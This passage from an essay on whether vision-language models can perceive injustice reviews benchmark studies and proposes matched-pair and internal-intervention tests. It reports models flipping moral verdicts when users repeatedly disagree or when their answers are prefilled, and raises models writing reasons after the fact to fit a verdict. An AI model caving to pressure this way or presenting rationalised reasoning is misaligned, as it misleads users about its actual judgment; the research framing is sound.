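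Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tried five ways of changing a model's verdict without changing what makes the act right or wrong. Across 23 open models, an average of 40.3 per cent of verdicts changed. Repeated disagreement from the user changed about 59 per cent. Some of the other manipulations are open to dispute because they added invented legal or cultural background that a sensible person might take into account if it were true. The cleanest manipulation was to draw a symbol on the picture, such as a green tick or a red cross, which has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. This still changed about one verdict in eight.

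One of the LLaVA models changed fewer than 1 per cent of its verdicts in response to these symbols but more than 95 per cent when the user kept disagreeing. The small effect of the ticks is not good evidence of robustness if the model made little use of the pictures.

Pictures can affect what models choose. *ABHBench* (2026) tested models on a dilemma about sacrificing an android for information, using a written version and a video game version with pictures and dialogue. GPT-4.1 mini sacrificed the android every time in the written version and never in the game version. When the researchers added the pictures and dialogue to the written dilemma step by step, the pictures greatly reduced how often larger models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 chose the sacrifice. These results don't show whether the pictures drew attention to something that matters, such as a vulnerable android, or just made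 the models more squeamish. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that visual input made models' moral reasoning worse and increased their demographic bias.

Most of the models named here date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. The scores are therefore better evidence of the kinds of errors to look for than of the limits of machine vision.

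### Picking out what matters

A written test case usually states what matters, unlike a photograph of a food queue. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps language models. They asked GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 to list the morally relevant features of written cases and explain their importance. Hundreds of people then compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from AI systems.

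The first experiment used 12 published cases. Raters thought that four of the six models identified the relevant features better than people without training in philosophy, and none did worse. The second used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and avoided loaded words like "steal". In that experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the untrained people, and none of the others did better.

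The reversal is real but modest. The researchers estimate that raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one in about 58 per cent of comparisons in the first experiment, and the human answer to Claude's in about 59 per cent in the second. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case, so the human answers represent careful amateurs more than average ones. Professional philosophers did no better than the amateurs.

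Newer results are more favourable. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave 1,000 written cases to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. They repeated the cases with irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat history added. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, lists for the same case with and without the additions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

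The researchers point out that a model could be perfectly stable by giving the same vague list every time, so stability is not enough. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also addresses quality and reports that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts.

All of this concerns text, and both of Kilov's teams asked explicitly for morally relevant features. In Blum's subway example, Joan noticed the woman's discomfort without anyone asking her a moral question. For a comparable test, researchers could ask a model only to describe the food queue and see whether it mentions who got the larger box.

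### A hundred matched pairs

Kilov and colleagues' 2026 test checks whether a model ignores morally irrelevant details. We also need to test whether it responds to relevant ones. Researchers could photograph 100 pairs of scenes in which only the morally relevant fact changes. In one pair, a distributor hands a large box of food and a small one to a couple and a family of six. The couple gets the large box in the first picture, and the family gets it in the second. The people's positions and neutral expressions are the same in both, but only the first handout is unfair. The researchers would show the model each picture separately and ask whether anyone is acting wrongly. The model would get a pair right only if it judged both pictures correctly.

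A model that relied on a surface cue, such as unequal boxes, would give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it would get one right and the other wrong. It would label 100 of the 200 pictures correctly but get no complete pairs. On an ordinary test, the same model could score well if most of the unfair scenes happened to contain unequal boxes and most of the fair ones didn't. A model that guessed at random would also get about half the pictures right, but it would get about 25 complete pairs.

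If a model judges each picture correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting both pictures in a pair right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so we should expect it to get about 81 of the 100 pairs. If it makes 20 mistakes, it gets 80 pairs right when they all fall in different pairs, and 90 when they fall two to a pair. A model whose true rate is 81 per cent of pairs will usually score between 73 and 89 on a set of this size because of chance.

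The researchers should add control pairs in which only something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the boxes or a green tick in the corner, and the verdict should stay the same. They should also include pairs about other wrongs, such as a woman taking a wallet from her friend's bag in one version and putting it back in the other. Otherwise, a model might pass by learning a narrow rule about large families and large boxes.

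A model that did well on all of these would show that it is sensitive to what makes the acts wrong and reliable about it, at least for scenes like these. A high score would not show how the model reached its verdicts, because Väyrynen's practised judge would also pass.

### Whether the model infers

Engineers call every run of a trained model "inference", but in Audi's narrower sense an inference needs premises. He notes that some writers also use the word for how the visual system determines an object's position relative to the viewer. If that counts as inference, the model infers, but so does anyone who sees a cup, so no perception would meet the condition.

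The issue is therefore whether anything in the model serves as a premise. Some of the model's numbers may encode the fact that two families with equal needs got unequal boxes, others may encode the rule that equal needs call for equal shares, and the verdict may depend on both. That would look very much like an inference, even if the model never wrote the rule down. Alternatively, training may have linked this type of handout directly to the word "unfair".

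Researchers can test whether a model's verdicts rest on a general belief by altering its internals, which they couldn't do with Mr Jaded. Suppose a small change made the model stop endorsing the written principle of equal shares. If its verdicts on pictures of food, medicine and wages also changed, it was probably using something like a general belief. If those verdicts stayed the same, they probably didn't rest on the principle.

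Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning would not settle whether its verdict relies on premises. Audi accepts that one belief can rest on another even if the person never went through any steps of reasoning. Rabby and colleagues required a one-letter verdict, which left no room for written reasons, but the processing behind the letter might still have relied on premises.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write, "The couple received the large box. The family of six needs more food. So this is unfair." What a model has already written affects what it writes next, so these sentences can serve as premises. When they do, the model infers its verdict even in Audi's narrow sense. But it may instead have reached the verdict while processing the picture and then written reasons to fit it. Researchers could test this by changing the first sentence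 to say that the family of six received the large box, keeping the picture the same, and letting the model continue from there. The verdict rests on the written reasoning if it changes to fit the new sentence. If the model still calls the distribution unfair, the reasoning probably only accompanied the verdict.

One of Liu and colleagues' manipulations comes close to this. They began a model's answer with words that contradicted its original verdict, such as "Yes, it is acceptable to", and the final verdict changed in about 63 per cent of cases. This isn't quite the experiment we need, because they supplied a conclusion rather than a reason, but it shows how strongly the text of a model's answer can outweigh what is in the picture.

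Written reasoning can make a model more reliable. Rabby and colleagues found that telling models to reason step by step from what was visible cut the rate of reversals on the real images from 26.98 to 0.71 per cent in the best case. But this instruction may also turn a perceptual response into an inferred one, so anyone who wants to show that a model perceives injustice would have to get the same reliability without the written steps.

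*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* claims in its abstract that pictures activate "intuition-like pathways" that override the more deliberate reasoning models show with text alone. If so, models may respond more directly to pictures than to stories. But a less deliberate response could still rest on premises, and the researchers found that it was worse.

### Emotion-like states in a model

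A model is a clean test of the identity and dependence claims only if it has no emotions, and that is uncertain. Language models learn from text full of anger, pity and guilt, and they have to represent these emotions to predict what an angry character will say next. A model could have an internal state that becomes active when someone is treated unfairly and makes the model's replies harsher. Such a state would do part of what indignation does in people, whether or not the model felt anything.

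Defenders of emotional intuitionism could say that this state is what detects the unfairness and is the machine's equivalent of an emotion. Their opponents could answer that an emotion has to be felt, so an unfelt state isn't one. Hutton can't easily use that answer, either for or against the model's critics, because Hutton's reply to Mr Jaded relies on emotions that may go entirely unnoticed.

Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads about outrage, check whether it also appears when the model sees an unfair handout, and then suppress it. If the model still got as many matched pairs right, it didn't need that pattern. If it got fewer right, the result would be ambiguous, because people write about outrage and injustice together. The model may therefore use some of the same activity to represent both, and suppressing one could damage the other. The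 researchers would then have to check whether the model could still explain what injustice is and recognise it in unemotional descriptions, such as a table of who received what.

Kilov and colleagues' 2026 test provides some indirect evidence. They placed unrelated sad, neutral or happy stories before some cases. The happy stories most consistently changed how many features the models listed, but none changed the content much. If the stories put the models into anything like a mood, it had little effect on what the models picked out as morally relevant. A state like indignation at the case itself might have more effect.

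### A perceiver with no emotional past

Defenders of the developmental claim can say that even people with psychopathy had enough emotion to learn from, but this reply doesn't apply to a system that has never had any emotion. If such a system could perceive injustice, in a sense of "perceive" that doesn't require consciousness, the developmental claim would be false as stated.

They might answer that training gives a model something like an emotional history. In one common method, the training process rewards some answers and penalises others, which makes the penalised answers less likely. A child who gets scolded for hitting also becomes less likely to hit. But scolding works partly by being unpleasant, whereas a penalty can change a model's parameters without the model feeling anything bad. If any process that discourages a response counts as emotion, the developmental claim amounts to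 little more than the claim that perceivers have to learn from their mistakes.

Training on human judgements makes it harder to show that a system perceives morally without emotion. *MoralCLIP* (2025) describes a system trained to group pictures and captions by their moral content. Its training set of 15,000 labelled image-text pairs was expanded from the Socio-Moral Image Database, whose pictures carry moral ratings from people. The system may never have felt anything, but the people who rated the pictures presumably did. Their feelings could have determined which pictures they called harmful or unfair, and so what the system learned.

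If such a system did perceive injustice, the developmental claim would still be false, because it is about the perceiver's own emotions. But this would not refute the broader claim that nobody could have learned to perceive value unless *somebody* had felt emotions. The system would be like the girl who never takes offence but learns what rudeness is from people who do.

Human labels also make it harder to show that the system perceives anything moral. It may only predict what people would call wrong, as Levy suspects psychopathic offenders do. In their 2025 paper, Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at mathematics. A model trained on the moral judgments of a homophobic society might likewise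 label a kiss between two men as wrong, and that answer would count as correct on a test scored by the same society's labels.

General-purpose models have the same problem even without special moral training, because the text they learn from is full of moral verdicts. Lin and colleagues found that the answers of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models didn't correlate strongly, although the models belong to the same family. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model's moral verdicts depend largely on its training data.

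Researchers could run a cleaner test by training a model on pictures, videos and text with as many moral verdicts removed as possible. They could then show it a few unfair handouts of food, labelled only as belonging to one group, and see whether it put unfair wages and unfair shares of medicine in the same group. The matched pairs would show whether it was detecting unfairness or just inequality. People would still supply the few labels, but these could hardly contain enough information to explain success with new kinds of wrong.

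The researchers would have to choose carefully which emotions to remove from the videos. They should remove an onlooker's indignation, because it gives the model a moral verdict, but keep a hungry child's distress. That distress is one of the base properties that make an unfair handout wrong, and a model that never saw anyone suffer couldn't learn which acts cause suffering.
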